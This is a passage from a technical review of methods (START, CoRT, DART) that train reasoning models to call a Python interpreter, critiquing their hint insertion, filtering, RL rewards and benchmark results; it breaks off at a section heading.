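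Some of the baselines are questionable. QwQ-32B-Preview has the same scores in both versions of the paper, to the decimal, so the team may not have remeasured it when they changed the sampling. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the October version of the CoRT paper, gives R1-Qwen-32B 59.0% on AIME 2025 over 16 samples, compared with 54.2% in the START paper. The two papers share a first author. Against the higher baseline, START's gain on this test falls from 9.1 points to 4.3. START's scores are also long out of date, as the CoRT paper already lists OpenAI's o4-mini with tools at 98.4% on AIME 2024.

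For programming, the team trained QwQ-32B-Preview with the debugging hints and tested it on 112 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 47.3%. It stayed at 92.3% on easy problems and rose from 46.0% to 84.6% on medium ones and from 10.2% to 12.2% on hard ones. These figures are consistent only if the medium group has about 14 problems, so the gain there is five or six problems.

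### Where the gain comes from

Fine-tuning on 40,000 correct solutions might improve a model whether or not the solutions contain code. To test this, Li and colleagues sampled 32 ordinary text solutions per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, kept at most one correct solution for each problem and fine-tuned the model on those. Its average accuracy on the four mathematics tests stayed at 65.2%, compared with 75.1% for START. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of two problems out of 30, and rose slightly on the other three tests.

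This is good evidence that extra practice doesn't explain START's scores. It doesn't show that START reasons better, because START had a Python interpreter during the test and the text-only model did not. A more useful comparison is between START and the untrained model when the untrained model also has the interpreter and gets hints at the end of its thinking. The table uses the single-pass scores from the appendix, which are the same in both versions of the paper.

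| Test | Untrained, no hint | One hint | Three hints | START, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests, average | 65.2 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| GPQA | 58.5 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 47.3 |

In mathematics, giving the untrained model three hints recovers nearly nine-tenths of START's improvement, though Li and colleagues describe the gains from hints alone as modest next to START's. Their description does fit the gains from a single hint. On AIME 2025, the untrained model with three hints scores 53.3%, higher than START's 47.1%. Training has a clearer advantage in science and programming, where end-of-thinking hints hardly help. It also makes hints mostly unnecessary. When the team inserted three hints into START, its GPQA score fell from 63.6% to 61.6%, though some mathematics scores rose. They suggest that the hints add little because START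 already writes such sentences.

A developer who only needs better results on competition mathematics could therefore accept longer reasoning traces instead of retraining the model. Leaving the weights unchanged would also preserve the model's native reasoning.

The team also trained QwQ-32B-Preview on each type of hint separately, with 5,000 mathematical traces each time.

| Hints in the training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | Average |
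|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 90.6 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| Complex calculation | 91.5 | 52.3 | 41.2 | 83.2 | 67.0 |
| General | 91.8 | 51.6 | 42.6 | 83.2 | 67.3 |
| Logic check | 92.4 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 86.9 | 69.1 |
| Deeper thinking | 93.1 | 58.4 | 44.4 | 85.5 | 70.3 |
| Alternative method | 93.1 | 55.5 | 45.6 | 87.5 | 70.4 |
| Self-reflection | 92.8 | 54.6 | 48.2 | 89.6 | 71.3 |
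| All six, mixed | 93.4 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 91.5 | 72.4 |

The hint about calculation helps least, which is surprising because calculation is the obvious reason to give a model Python. Hints to check the work or try another method help two to three times as much. Perhaps models gain more from an independent check on the whole argument than from exact arithmetic. A mixture of hints does best, but scores only 1.1 points higher than self-reflection alone.

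The exact order of the rows in this table is not very reliable. START-0, whose seed data also mixes the hint types, averaged 69.0% on the same four tests, 3.4 points below the table's mixed model. Li and colleagues don't explain this gap, which is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring rows.

### When hints do more harm than good

While generating data, Li and colleagues found that 33.0% of the traces with wrong answers became right after a hint, while 10.4% of those with right answers became wrong. They conclude that a hint is over three times more likely to correct an error than to introduce one, and they call the net effect strongly positive. But these rates apply to groups of different sizes, so the net effect also depends on how many traces were right to begin with.

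Let $a$ be the accuracy before the hint. If the two rates are the same at every accuracy, the hint changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = 0.330\,(1-a) - 0.104\,a = 0.330 - 0.434\,a$$

which is zero at $a = 0.330/0.434 \approx 0.76$. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 problems right. Hints fix 165 of its 500 failures and break 52 of its 500 successes, for a net gain of 113. A model that gets 900 right has only 100 failures, of which hints fix 33, while they break about 94 successes. It ends up 61 problems worse off. Above 76%, then, hinting every trace and keeping whatever comes out would do net harm.

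The assumption of constant rates is wrong, at least for hints at the end of thinking. The formula can be compared with the measured effect of one such hint on QwQ-32B-Preview.

| Test | Before the hint | Predicted after | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 55.6 | 47.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 61.3 | 53.3 |
| AMC23 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 85.0 |
| MATH500 | 90.6 | 84.3 | 92.0 |

Hints helped less than predicted on the hard tests and more than predicted on the easy ones. Even if the hint fixed a third of the wrong answers on MATH500, it could have broken at most about 2% of the right ones. Difficulty probably explains much of this. When a model checks its answer to a problem it finds easy, it will usually confirm the answer. If it has misunderstood a hard problem, it is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its code. The hint's placement may matter too, because these tests used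 only hints at the end, while the data-generation rates presumably include hints inserted in the middle of an argument.

Useless hints could have produced the same table if QwQ-32B-Preview was already right on about 76% of the problems in question, an accuracy that Li and colleagues don't report. Suppose the hinted attempt was simply another try with the same chance of success as the first. On average, as many problems would then go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If $f$ is the share of wrong traces that become right and $b$ the share of right traces that become wrong, then $(1-a)f = ab$, or $a = f/(f+b)$, which for the published rates is again 76%. A control that inserted "Wait" without mentioning Python would have helped to separate the effect of the hint from the effect of a second chance.

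### What the filter changes

If a hint turns a right answer into a wrong one, filtering keeps the trace out of the training set, and the developer loses only the computing time. A library of mediocre hints can therefore produce usable data if enough attempts succeed.

The stricter filter, which also requires the plain attempt to have failed, seems to work slightly better. With equal amounts of data, START-0 averaged 69.0% when the team used this filter and 67.6% when they kept every trace with a correct answer. This may be because the strict filter favours problems where code was needed. But it also keeps some traces that succeeded by luck. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time with or without a hint, it will fail the plain attempt and pass the hinted one 24% of the time, and the hint will seem to have helped. Li and colleagues sampled several times for each hint, which should reduce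 this problem but can't remove it.

Filtering on final answers cannot show whether the code contributed anything, because a trace can reach the right answer by ordinary reasoning and include a pointless program along the way. Filtering also doesn't protect the finished model's users. Once START writes its own hints, nobody discards the attempts in which a hint caused a wrong answer, so it matters again how many answers the hints fix and how many they break. The seed set gives the model little help in judging when not to use code, because it contains only problems that the model had failed without code.

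### Does START keep its reasoning?

Li and colleagues say START retains QwQ-32B-Preview's way of thinking, and their sample traces look much like the original model's, with code added. But they report no test of START with the interpreter switched off, so they would not have noticed a loss of native ability like the one Cheng and colleagues later found in another model.

On AMC23, START's traces averaged 3,534 tokens, 36% fewer than QwQ-32B-Preview's 5,487, and its accuracy was 14 points higher. Li and colleagues attribute the reduction in length to short programs that replace long written calculations.

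START kept the original model's habit of checking its work, which sometimes helped and sometimes wasted effort. In an astronomy question from GPQA, START was leaning towards a factor of 1.1, ran the calculation in Python, got 4.5 and changed its answer. In a problem from AIME 2024, Python gave the correct answer, 110, but START then checked by hand whether 289 divides 146,410,001. It tried a quotient that was slightly too large, was off by 1,156 and decided that the program was probably wrong. But 1,156 is four times 289, so the division works. START recovered by a different route, after many lines of arithmetic that the program had made unnecessary. None of the hints in the library discourage such unnecessary checks.

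In the preprint, Li and colleagues warn about disrupting the model's flow of thought, so they inserted hints only at the end when testing the untrained model. They add that the best choice and position of hints could vary with the task. The EMNLP paper drops the warning and instead suggests that better timing could improve efficiency. Neither version compares training on mid-trace hints with training on end-of-thinking hints, so any harm from interrupting the model remains unknown.

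### How far the habit carries

START was trained on math and programming problems, but it also uses Python in other subjects. The clearest example is rdkit, a Python library for working with molecules. No training trace used rdkit, yet START called it 252 times on GPQA, more than any other library. On the same questions, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 47.3% in chemistry and from 73.8% to 80.0% in physics, where problems often need long calculations. It stayed at 68.4% in biology.

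Li and colleagues see the rdkit calls as strong evidence that the model learned a general principle of when and how to seek outside help. A more modest reading is that QwQ-32B-Preview already knew rdkit from code in its training data, and START made it inclined to write code in a new subject. That is still generalisation, and it's what a developer would want from a small library of hints. But the number of calls doesn't show how many ran properly or changed an answer.

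Gains on other kinds of question were small: 1.5 points on LogicBench (logical reasoning), 2.4 on TheoremQA (applying theorems) and 1.1 on TabMWP (word problems based on tables). A model trained only on self-reflection hints used Python in various other ways during testing, so a developer may not need a separate hint for every use.

The library transfers less well than the habit. Its six short sentences suit mathematics, but programming needed its own template and insertion point, and a task where Python doesn't help would need something different. Even in mathematics, random placement means a hint about complex calculations can appear where there is nothing to calculate, or long after the model has finished the arithmetic by hand. Li and colleagues name the design and placement of hints as a direction for future work. For CoRT, they chose positions by hand to suit the reasoning, because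 language models placed the hints too imprecisely.

It's also unclear how well START works on newer models. Accuracy fell when Li and colleagues, the DART team, re-ran it on two Qwen3 models in 2026, but they used a looser filter and a higher learning rate than the original paper did.

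## Hints placed by human annotators: CoRT, June to October 2025

START inserted hints at random points or at the end of the thinking, and none of them discouraged the model from redoing Python's arithmetic by hand. CoRT, by some of the same researchers, addresses both problems by having people read the traces and choose where to insert hints. Li and colleagues released a preprint in June 2025 and an expanded version in October for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Training on only 30 annotated traces made the models' reasoning much shorter, but the final models were slightly less accurate than models trained on traces with one fixed sentence at the start.

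### A single opening hint

Li and colleagues call their simpler method prompt-hint. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a Python interpreter and about a page of instructions to write several programs per solution, including the names of libraries that could help. Software then began each reasoning trace with a proposal to "solve this problem step by step using multiple python code calls". This opening raised R1's use of code from 50% to 90% of test problems.

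The team ran this method on STILL3, a public set of 820 mathematics problems, and collected 800 traces. They then fine-tuned R1-Qwen-32B on the traces for 17 epochs (passes through the data). The only human work was writing one prompt and one sentence.

### Two faults in the traces

R1 now wrote code often, but not always where it would save effort. Li and colleagues describe two faults. In "delayed code computation", the model works through a long calculation in words and only then writes a program to confirm the result. In "code result distrust", the model runs a program and then redoes the calculation in words to check the result. The opening hint can't prevent either fault, because it only encourages the model to write code somewhere in the trace.

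Their other method, hint-engineering, keeps the opening sentence and adds a hint for each fault. When the model starts a heavy calculation by hand, the hint is "It looks tedious, and we can use python code to simplify the reasoning", followed by the characters that open a Python block. When the model starts to recheck Python's output, the hint is "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations".

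### The annotation loop

The October version sets out the procedure step by step:

1. The model writes a complete trace.
2. An annotator reads it. If nothing needs correcting, the trace is finished.
3. Otherwise, the annotator finds the step where the model goes wrong and writes a hint for it.
4. Software inserts the hint at that step, and the model continues from there. The annotator then reads the new trace.

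The loop ends when the trace is acceptable or the budget runs out. Each hint changes everything after it, so it makes sense to correct the earliest fault first, and a trace that needs three hints takes four rounds of reading. Li and colleagues don't report how many hints a typical trace needed, how many annotators they had or how long the work took.

The worked example in CoRT is a 2023 AIME problem about two parallelepipeds (slanted boxes) of different shapes. Every face of both is a rhombus with diagonals √21 and √31. The ratio of the larger volume to the smaller is $m/n$ in lowest terms, and the answer is $m+n$.

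Half of each diagonal forms a right triangle with a side of the rhombus, so the side is $s = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{21+31} = \sqrt{13}$. The angles between the edges have cosine $c = 5/26$ in one solid and $c = -5/26$ in the other, and the volume is

$$V = s^3\sqrt{1 - 3c^2 + 2c^3}$$

At about this point, R1 began to calculate the two volumes by hand. The annotator inserted the hint about tedious calculation, and R1 wrote a short program using exact fractions and roots. Python returned 63√2/2 and 31√2, which gives a ratio of 63/62 and an answer of 125. A hint not to doubt Python then kept R1 from verifying these values by hand. The finished trace was about 5,000 tokens shorter than the one with only the opening hint.

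The timing of the first of these hints was important. R1 had just reached a formula it could put into a program, and within a few more lines it would have finished the arithmetic itself, so the program could only have confirmed the result.

### Why people chose the insertion points

Li and colleagues first tried to automate hint placement with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but found the results "insufficiently precise". They give no error rate or examples of misplaced hints, so it's hard to judge how poorly the two models did. The failure may also have been due more to the limits of early 2025 models than to the difficulty of the task, since other teams later used stronger models to write and place hints successfully.

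The CoRT team annotated 30 AIME problems by hand. All were from before 2024, so the team could still test on the 2024 and 2025 competitions. They fine-tuned R1-Qwen-32B on the 30 traces for 40 epochs. To get more data without more annotation, they relied on the fine-tuned model to reproduce, on its own, the behavior it had learned from the traces.

### From 30 traces to 830, and then to a smaller model

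The next stage was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model that had been trained on the 30 traces attempted each of the 820 STILL3 problems several times, and the team discarded attempts that had wrong answers or showed either of the two faults. The remaining attempts and the 30 annotated traces made up the 830 examples for another round of fine-tuning. According to the main text, this round started from the original R1-Qwen-32B, but according to an appendix, it continued from the model trained on the 30 traces.

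Li and colleagues don't explain how they recognised the two faults in so many attempts. Deciding whether an attempt contains a fault is easier than finding the exact place to interrupt it, so a language model may have been good enough to do the filtering. If people did it, the method needed much more human work than the 30 annotations.

The team lacked the resources to run RL on a 32-billion-parameter model, so they moved to R1-Qwen-1.5B. They distilled the 32B prompt-hint and hint-engineering models into separate copies of it, using about 10,000 mathematics problems. They then trained both copies with GRPO on 1,000 hard problems, each of which the model had solved in exactly one of eight attempts. Using 5,000 or 20,000 problems of mixed difficulty instead didn't raise peak accuracy. A model could run up to 15 programs per attempt, after which software inserted a message telling it to finish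 without code.

The reward for an attempt was

$$R = R_a + \omega R_c$$

where $R_a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_c$ is −1 if every program in the attempt failed to run and 0 otherwise. The team set $\omega$ to 0.1. This looks like a mild penalty, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, and one of them contains only failed programs. That attempt then gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whatever the value of $\omega$. Without the penalty, all eight advantages would be zero. This situation can't have been rare, because a model that solves a problem one time in eight will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time.

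The prompt-hint model's peak accuracy on AIME 2024 was 43.1% with the penalty and 37.9% without it. The hint-engineering model's was 41.0% with the penalty and 38.3% without it. Training was less stable with $\omega = 0.5$, although that run started from a different fine-tuned model.

### Accuracy: the opening hint does slightly better

The table shows percentages averaged over 16 attempts per problem for AIME and AMC23 and over four for the other two tests. OlympiadBench has 675 problems from olympiad-level competitions. All models except the base models had access to Python.

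| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **32B** | | | | | | |
| Base | 72.9 | 59.0 | 88.8 | 94.3 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Opening hint, 800 traces | 77.3 | 65.0 | 95.0 | 96.6 | 75.1 | 81.8 |
| 30 annotated traces | 72.1 | 60.2 | 91.3 | 94.4 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
| Annotated traces plus RFT | 76.7 | 67.1 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 73.4 | 81.3 |
| **1.5B** | | | | | | |
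| Base | 28.8 | 21.8 | 62.9 | 83.9 | 43.3 | 48.1 |
| Opening hint, distilled | 30.6 | 25.0 | 63.1 | 83.3 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Annotated, distilled | 34.0 | 23.5 | 64.6 | 84.2 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| Opening hint, after RL | 43.1 | 30.2 | 73.8 | 87.3 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Annotated, after RL | 41.0 | 29.4 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 55.6 | 56.4 |

Training on the 30 annotated traces alone raised the average by only 0.3 points. RFT added another 3.5 points, which brought the 32B model's average close to the prompt-hint model's but not above it. The final prompt-hint model scores higher on four of the five tests at 32B, all but AIME 2025, and on all five at 1.5B after RL. Most of these differences are small, and Li and colleagues don't test whether they are statistically significant.

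CoRT tests the annotated models against the base models. The 32B model's gain of 3.8 points has a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Most of that gain comes from the three smaller benchmarks. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which together have 1,175 problems, the model improved by less than one point. The 1.5B model's gain is larger and statistically significant (p = 0.013).

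Three other comparisons suggest that hints contributed only part of the improvement:

- STILL-3-Tool-32B, which another team trained on tool-using traces obtained by prompting, averages 81.0%. The opening hint adds less than a point to that, and the annotations even less.
- DeepScaleR, the 1.5B model trained by RL without Python, averages 56.3%, almost the same as the annotated model after RL.
- The AIME 2024 scores after RL are the same as the peaks of the training curves. The team therefore seems to have chosen the checkpoints by their results on a test that it then reported, which favours both RL models on that test.

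Li and colleagues also didn't give the base models an interpreter and hints at test time. For START, giving the base model both had recovered most of the improvement in mathematics without training.

### Tokens: what the annotations improved

Training on the 30 annotated traces alone had cut the 32B model's token use by about 30%. With RFT, the reduction was 36.3% across all five tests. The RFT model also used 40–50% fewer tokens than the prompt-hint model on AIME 2024, and about half as many as QwQ-32B, a reasoning model without tools (7,000 against 14,000). Li and colleagues describe the performance of the RFT model and QwQ-32B as the same, though QwQ-32B scored 79.5% and the RFT model 76.7%.

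The trade-off is clearest in the 1.5B models. After RL, the annotated model averaged 6,684 tokens per attempt on AIME 2024, and the prompt-hint model averaged 9,891. A developer could therefore run the annotated model three times with about as many tokens as two runs of the prompt-hint model, which may be worth more than two points of accuracy on a single attempt. The advantage is greater under a tight token limit. Before RL, with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the annotated model solved 22.7% of the problems, compared with 11.0% for the prompt-hint model and 12.1% for the base model.

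The token saving carried over to chemistry questions from GPQA, where the annotated 32B model with RFT used 29.0% fewer tokens than the base model and scored 47.5% instead of 40.6%. It called rdkit, a chemistry library that START had also used without training, in 81.3% of cases, while the base model never did. Li and colleagues call this spontaneous tool discovery. The comparison means little, however, if the base model had no interpreter here, as it had none in the mathematics tests.

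It isn't clear that the annotations were necessary for the savings. The RFT filter removed traces with delayed computation or needless rechecking, and Li and colleagues could have applied it to attempts by the prompt-hint model, but they didn't try this. If enough of those attempts had neither fault, a one-sentence hint and the filter might have produced similar training data without annotation. The two sets of traces also came from different models, which could account for some of the difference in accuracy. R1, a much larger model, generated the 800 prompt-hint traces, while the fine-tuned 32B model generated nearly all of those for the annotated version.

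RL then narrowed the gap between the two styles from 2.5 programs per attempt to about 0.8. The annotated 1.5B model fell from 4.4 to about 3.5, while the prompt-hint model rose from 1.9 to about 2.7. Li and colleagues nevertheless call this a divergence.

### Pass@k: more reliable on the same problems

With enough attempts, every 32B model in the comparison, including the base model, reached the same maximum scores of 93.3% on AIME 2024 (28 of 30 problems) and 99.2% on the hardest MATH500 problems. The annotated model with RFT reached the AIME score within eight attempts, while the others needed two to four times as many.

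So training made the model more reliable on problems that it could already solve sometimes. If no model could solve the remaining two AIME problems, the base model solved the other 28 about 78% of the time and the annotated RFT model about 82%. The result is also mildly reassuring about native reasoning, since the range of problems the model could solve didn't shrink. But AIME 2024 could hardly have shown that the range had grown, because only two problems were left to solve.

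At 1.5B, distillation didn't noticeably raise the ceiling either. RL raised accuracy at every number of attempts, which Li and colleagues describe as a higher ceiling. But they also note that the gains were largest with few attempts, which again suggests that RL mainly improved reliability.

Li and colleagues gave the trained models access to Python in all these tests, so there is no evidence on whether the models could still reason as well without it.

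### Code for calculating and code for checking

To see how the annotations changed the use of code, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 classify the programs written by the two final 32B models. A program counted as verification if it confirmed a result already in the trace, and as calculation if it produced a new one. For the annotated model, 51.1% of programs were calculation and 48.9% were verification.

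CoRT gives two conflicting figures for the share of the prompt-hint model's code used for verification. One paragraph says 68.2% and another in the same section says 82.4%, apparently for the same chart. Both figures appear in the June preprint and the October version, without explanation. Either figure supports the conclusion that the annotated model uses less of its code for verification, but the size of the change is uncertain.

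A problem from AIME 2024 illustrates the difference. It asks for the smallest sphere that can hold any box with surface area 54 and volume 23. The prompt-hint model reasoned in words to find the most elongated box, with sides 2, 2 and 23/4, and then used Python to confirm its surface area and volume. The annotated model reduced the question to the equation $a^3 - 27a + 46 = 0$ and used Python to solve it. Both gave the correct answer, 721.

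Li and colleagues regard the heavy use of verification as inefficient. Verification uses extra tokens, but it can also improve accuracy, as the results for START's self-reflection hints suggest. This may be part of why the prompt-hint model, which checks more, is slightly more accurate.

### Should a model trust Python?

Telling a model not to doubt Python's calculations could save tokens, but it could also remove the useful habit of checking its work. Li and colleagues reply that they discourage only the rechecking of numerical results, and that the model still checks the logic of its code. This distinction is sensible. In the parallelepiped problem, R1 had no need to multiply out the volumes again, but it was still worth checking the formula and the angles, because an error in either would have made the answer wrong even if Python calculated correctly.

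Later work supports the case against distrusting Python's output, which can lead to wrong answers as well as wasted tokens. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit more than 32,000 traces from models that other teams had trained by RL to use Python. Between 40% and 60% of the traces with wrong answers contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and Python's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In each of the 16 combinations of model and test, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct output. In one case, Python correctly returned 17 as the squared distance from the origin to the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$, but the model answered 18.

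Xu and colleagues' remedy is also to insert a hint, but its content depends on how confident the model was when it wrote the code. For a program of $n$ tokens, they take the highest probability the model gave to any token at each position, $p_i$, and compute the geometric mean

$$C = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

If $C$, the model's confidence in its code, is above a threshold, the inserted text tells the model to accept the Python output and answer. Otherwise, it tells the model to use the output to reconsider its reasoning and code. This method raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models without any training. Xu and colleagues warn against accepting tool results blindly.

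In CoRT, the annotator added the hint only after seeing that a check was redundant. The trained model has to judge for itself whether a check is redundant, and the wording of the hint is broader than its purpose. Python's arithmetic is exact for whole numbers and fractions but not for decimals. For example, it computes the cube root of 1,000 as 9.999999999999998, so a program that rounds down gets 9. A model that has learned never to doubt Python's calculations would miss this error.

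Models may also rely on code for things it can't establish. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared seven commercial models with and without Python on competition problems where code is useful but not sufficient. With Python, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. Among correct solutions, though, a GPT-5 judge rated the reasoning better without Python in 52.4% of comparisons. Typical flaws included testing many cases instead of proving a claim, or stopping once a program printed a plausible answer. The difference in quality was small, and it was reversed for two of the seven models. It grew with the number of programs, although harder problems may require more of them.

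Fatahi Bayat and colleagues don't fault a model for deriving the method itself and using code only for exact computation. CoRT's hint about tedious calculations encourages this use of code if the hint comes after the derivation.

It is harder to tell whether the trained model still checks its logic, because Li and colleagues don't measure such checks separately. If their RFT filter couldn't distinguish useful checks from redundant ones, it may have removed both. The annotated model's solution to the box problem shows what can go wrong without them. Python found three roots of the equation, 2, −1 + 2√6 and −1 − 2√6, and the model wrote that only 2 was valid. But −1 + 2√6 also gives a real box, roughly 3.9 by 3.9 by 1.5. The model's answer was right only because this second box has a shorter diagonal.

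The model checked its result by using Python to search numerically for the longest diagonal. But it started the search at the box it had already chosen, where this kind of search stops immediately. A search started at the other box would very likely have stopped there too. Rechecking Python's arithmetic wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the three roots were correct.

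## Letting the model choose where the hint goes: DART, January 2026

For CoRT, people chose where to insert hints because language models had placed them too imprecisely. DART uses the probabilities that the model being trained gives to possible next words, and inserts a hint where they suggest it would fit. It does this during reinforcement learning, so training can reinforce the hints that lead to right answers and discourage the others.

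Li and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong developed DART. They are a different team from the Li and colleagues behind START and CoRT. The DART team needed no annotators, but it reused the START team's six mathematical hints word for word. Apart from those hints, the method needs only problems with known answers. The team described the method as working "without human annotation" in the January preprint, and "without additional human annotation" in the version published that July at ACL, a conference on language processing. The second wording is more accurate because of the reused hints.

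### Growing a tree of attempts

For each training problem, DART builds a set of attempts that share some of their text:

1. The model writes two complete attempts without hints.
2. Software finds the six positions where the model was least certain how to continue. It considers only positions directly after the end of a clause, and it skips the last 20% of each attempt, where the model is usually settling on an answer.
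3. Software computes how probable the model finds each of the six hints at each of the six positions. It then draws one of these 36 combinations at random, in proportion to the probabilities.
4. Software inserts the chosen hint, the model writes a program, and the program's output goes into the trace, cut to its last 512 tokens if it is long.
5. The model continues to a final answer. It does this twice from the same hint, writing a new program each time, which adds two attempts that share their opening with an earlier one.
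6. Steps 2 to 5 run twice more, and a new hint can go inside a branch that already has one.

The result is a tree with eight endings, six of which follow at least one inserted hint. In general, $M$ attempts at each stage and $N$ rounds of branching produce $M(N+1)$ endings. The trained model doesn't need the hints or the branching, because it writes code unprompted.

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is

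$$H(t) = -\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is about 0.13. If it gives four tokens 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. A high value means that several continuations are open, so a different next sentence could take the solution somewhere new.

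The probability of a whole hint $h$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x, y_{<t}) = \prod_i \pi_\theta(h_i \mid x, y_{<t}, h_{<i})$$

Small differences in token probability compound in such a product. If the tokens of a ten-token hint have a typical probability of 0.20 at one position and 0.15 at another, the first position is about 18 times as likely to be drawn. Sampling this way improves on START's random placement because the model might plausibly have written the chosen hint itself, so training on it should change the model less.

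The product also favours short hints, and Li and colleagues don't describe any correction for length. The hint about checking one's approach, which was the more useful of the two in the START team's comparison, has twice as many words as the general hint. The DART team noticed that the model kept preferring a few hints, so they draw a combination at random instead of always taking the most probable one. They don't report how often each hint was used.

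### Scoring the branches

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In DART, the advantage depends on which part of the tree a token belongs to. Each ending has a value of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and each earlier part of the tree has the average value of the endings that grow from it. The advantage of a part $s$ is

$$A(s) = \big[r(s) - r(\text{root})\big] + \big[r(s) - r(\text{parent of } s)\big]$$

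where $r$ is the value and the root is the question itself. The first bracket compares this part with the whole tree. The second compares it with the text it grew from, and so with the other ways of continuing that text.

In a small tree with four endings, the model first writes one right attempt and one wrong one. Software then inserts a hint partway through the wrong attempt, and the two continuations from the hint both reach the right answer. Three of the four endings are right, so the root's value is 3/4. The part of the wrong attempt before the hint leads to three endings, two of them right, so its value is 2/3.

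| Part of the tree | Value | Minus root | Minus parent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempt, no hint | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Opening of the wrong attempt | 2/3 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Its original ending | 0 | −0.75 | −0.67 | −1.42 |
| Each hinted ending | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.58 |

The hinted endings score slightly higher than the attempt that succeeded alone, because they rescued an opening that had led to a wrong answer.

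Now suppose software had inserted the hint in the correct attempt instead, and both hinted continuations were again correct. The root's value is still 3/4, but the opening's value is 1, so each hinted ending gets only 0.25. GRPO would give each hinted ending 0.58 in both cases. DART therefore gives needed hints more credit than unneeded ones.

But an unnecessary hint still gets some credit. Each hinted ending gets exactly as much as the plain ending beside it, and there are two hinted endings for each plain one. As in supervised fine-tuning, training also pushes the hint's improbable words up harder than the model's own words. If the model sampled the hint itself, the hint would appear so rarely that these pushes would balance out over many attempts. Because software inserts the hint every time, the pushes don't balance out, and training can increase the use of code even on problems where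 code adds nothing.

### The model learns to write the hints

Li and colleagues mask only the interpreter's output, so the DART loss includes the hint tokens. The trained models' behaviour is consistent with this. The 4-billion-parameter model ran 10.7 programs per attempt on AIME 2024, although the test prompt asks for a solution and a boxed answer without mentioning Python or tools. The hint includes the characters that open a code block, so masking it would have removed the most direct training signal for starting a program. The trained model also uses the library's phrasing. In one trace it begins a sentence with "I can use Python to" and then describes a function of its own.

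In that trace, the function used a variable that the model had never defined. The interpreter returned an error, and the model wrote a complete program that worked. In another example, a counting problem about ice-cream flavours, the model had already found the correct total of 2,016 before it checked the answer in Python. The program confirmed the total, and the model then wrote several more sentences reaffirming it. The CoRT team would have called this delayed code computation, and DART has no hint or penalty that discourages it.

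### Results on two models

The team trained Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which is smaller but had more thorough post-training. They used 2,795 mathematics problems that the 4B model had solved in at most three of five attempts. For comparison, they trained the same models with several other methods. One was UTIR, their name for a method from Lin and Xu's *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) designed to encourage early use of code without inserting hints. Each table cell gives pass@1 and then pass@8, in percent.

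| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507** | | | |
| None | 52.2 / 71.9 | 46.4 / 65.0 | 66.0 / 83.3 |
| RL, text only | 69.2 / 85.7 | 61.5 / 84.1 | 65.5 / 82.8 |
| RL, prompt asking for programs | 71.3 / 82.1 | 61.3 / 76.3 | 65.2 / 75.0 |
| UTIR | 70.6 / 87.6 | 63.9 / 78.0 | 66.1 / 81.9 |
| START, re-run | 44.3 / 65.2 | 38.5 / 58.9 | 55.8 / 82.2 |
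| DART | 73.5 / 91.4 | 65.6 / 85.8 | 66.7 / 83.8 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| None | 64.2 / 79.3 | 52.1 / 69.2 | 58.9 / 79.5 |
| RL, text only | 66.1 / 81.4 | 56.1 / 77.0 | 59.4 / 80.3 |
| RL, prompt asking for programs | 65.7 / 82.7 | 59.4 / 69.9 | 55.2 / 67.1 |
| UTIR | 69.1 / 84.6 | 61.1 / 75.0 | 59.7 / 80.7 |
| START, re-run | 35.8 / 58.2 | 30.3 / 49.8 | 35.9 / 67.6 |
| DART | 68.9 / 86.8 | 57.6 / 79.0 | 60.0 / 81.6 |

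Li and colleagues write that DART performs best among the methods that use tools. Among those methods, it has the highest pass@8 in every column and the highest pass@1 for the 4B model. For the 8B model, UTIR's pass@1 is higher than DART's by 0.2 points on AIME 2024 and 3.5 points on AIME 2025. The larger difference is about one problem in 30. On AIME 2025, DART also scores below the 8B model that was trained with a prompt asking for programs and never ran code while thinking.

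On the two AIME tests, text-only RL raised the 4B model's pass@1 by about four-fifths as much as DART did. DART scored about four points higher than text-only RL on each test with the 4B model, and 2.8 and 1.5 points higher with the 8B model. On GPQA, the two methods differed by about one point or less.

### How much of the gain is learning to finish in time?

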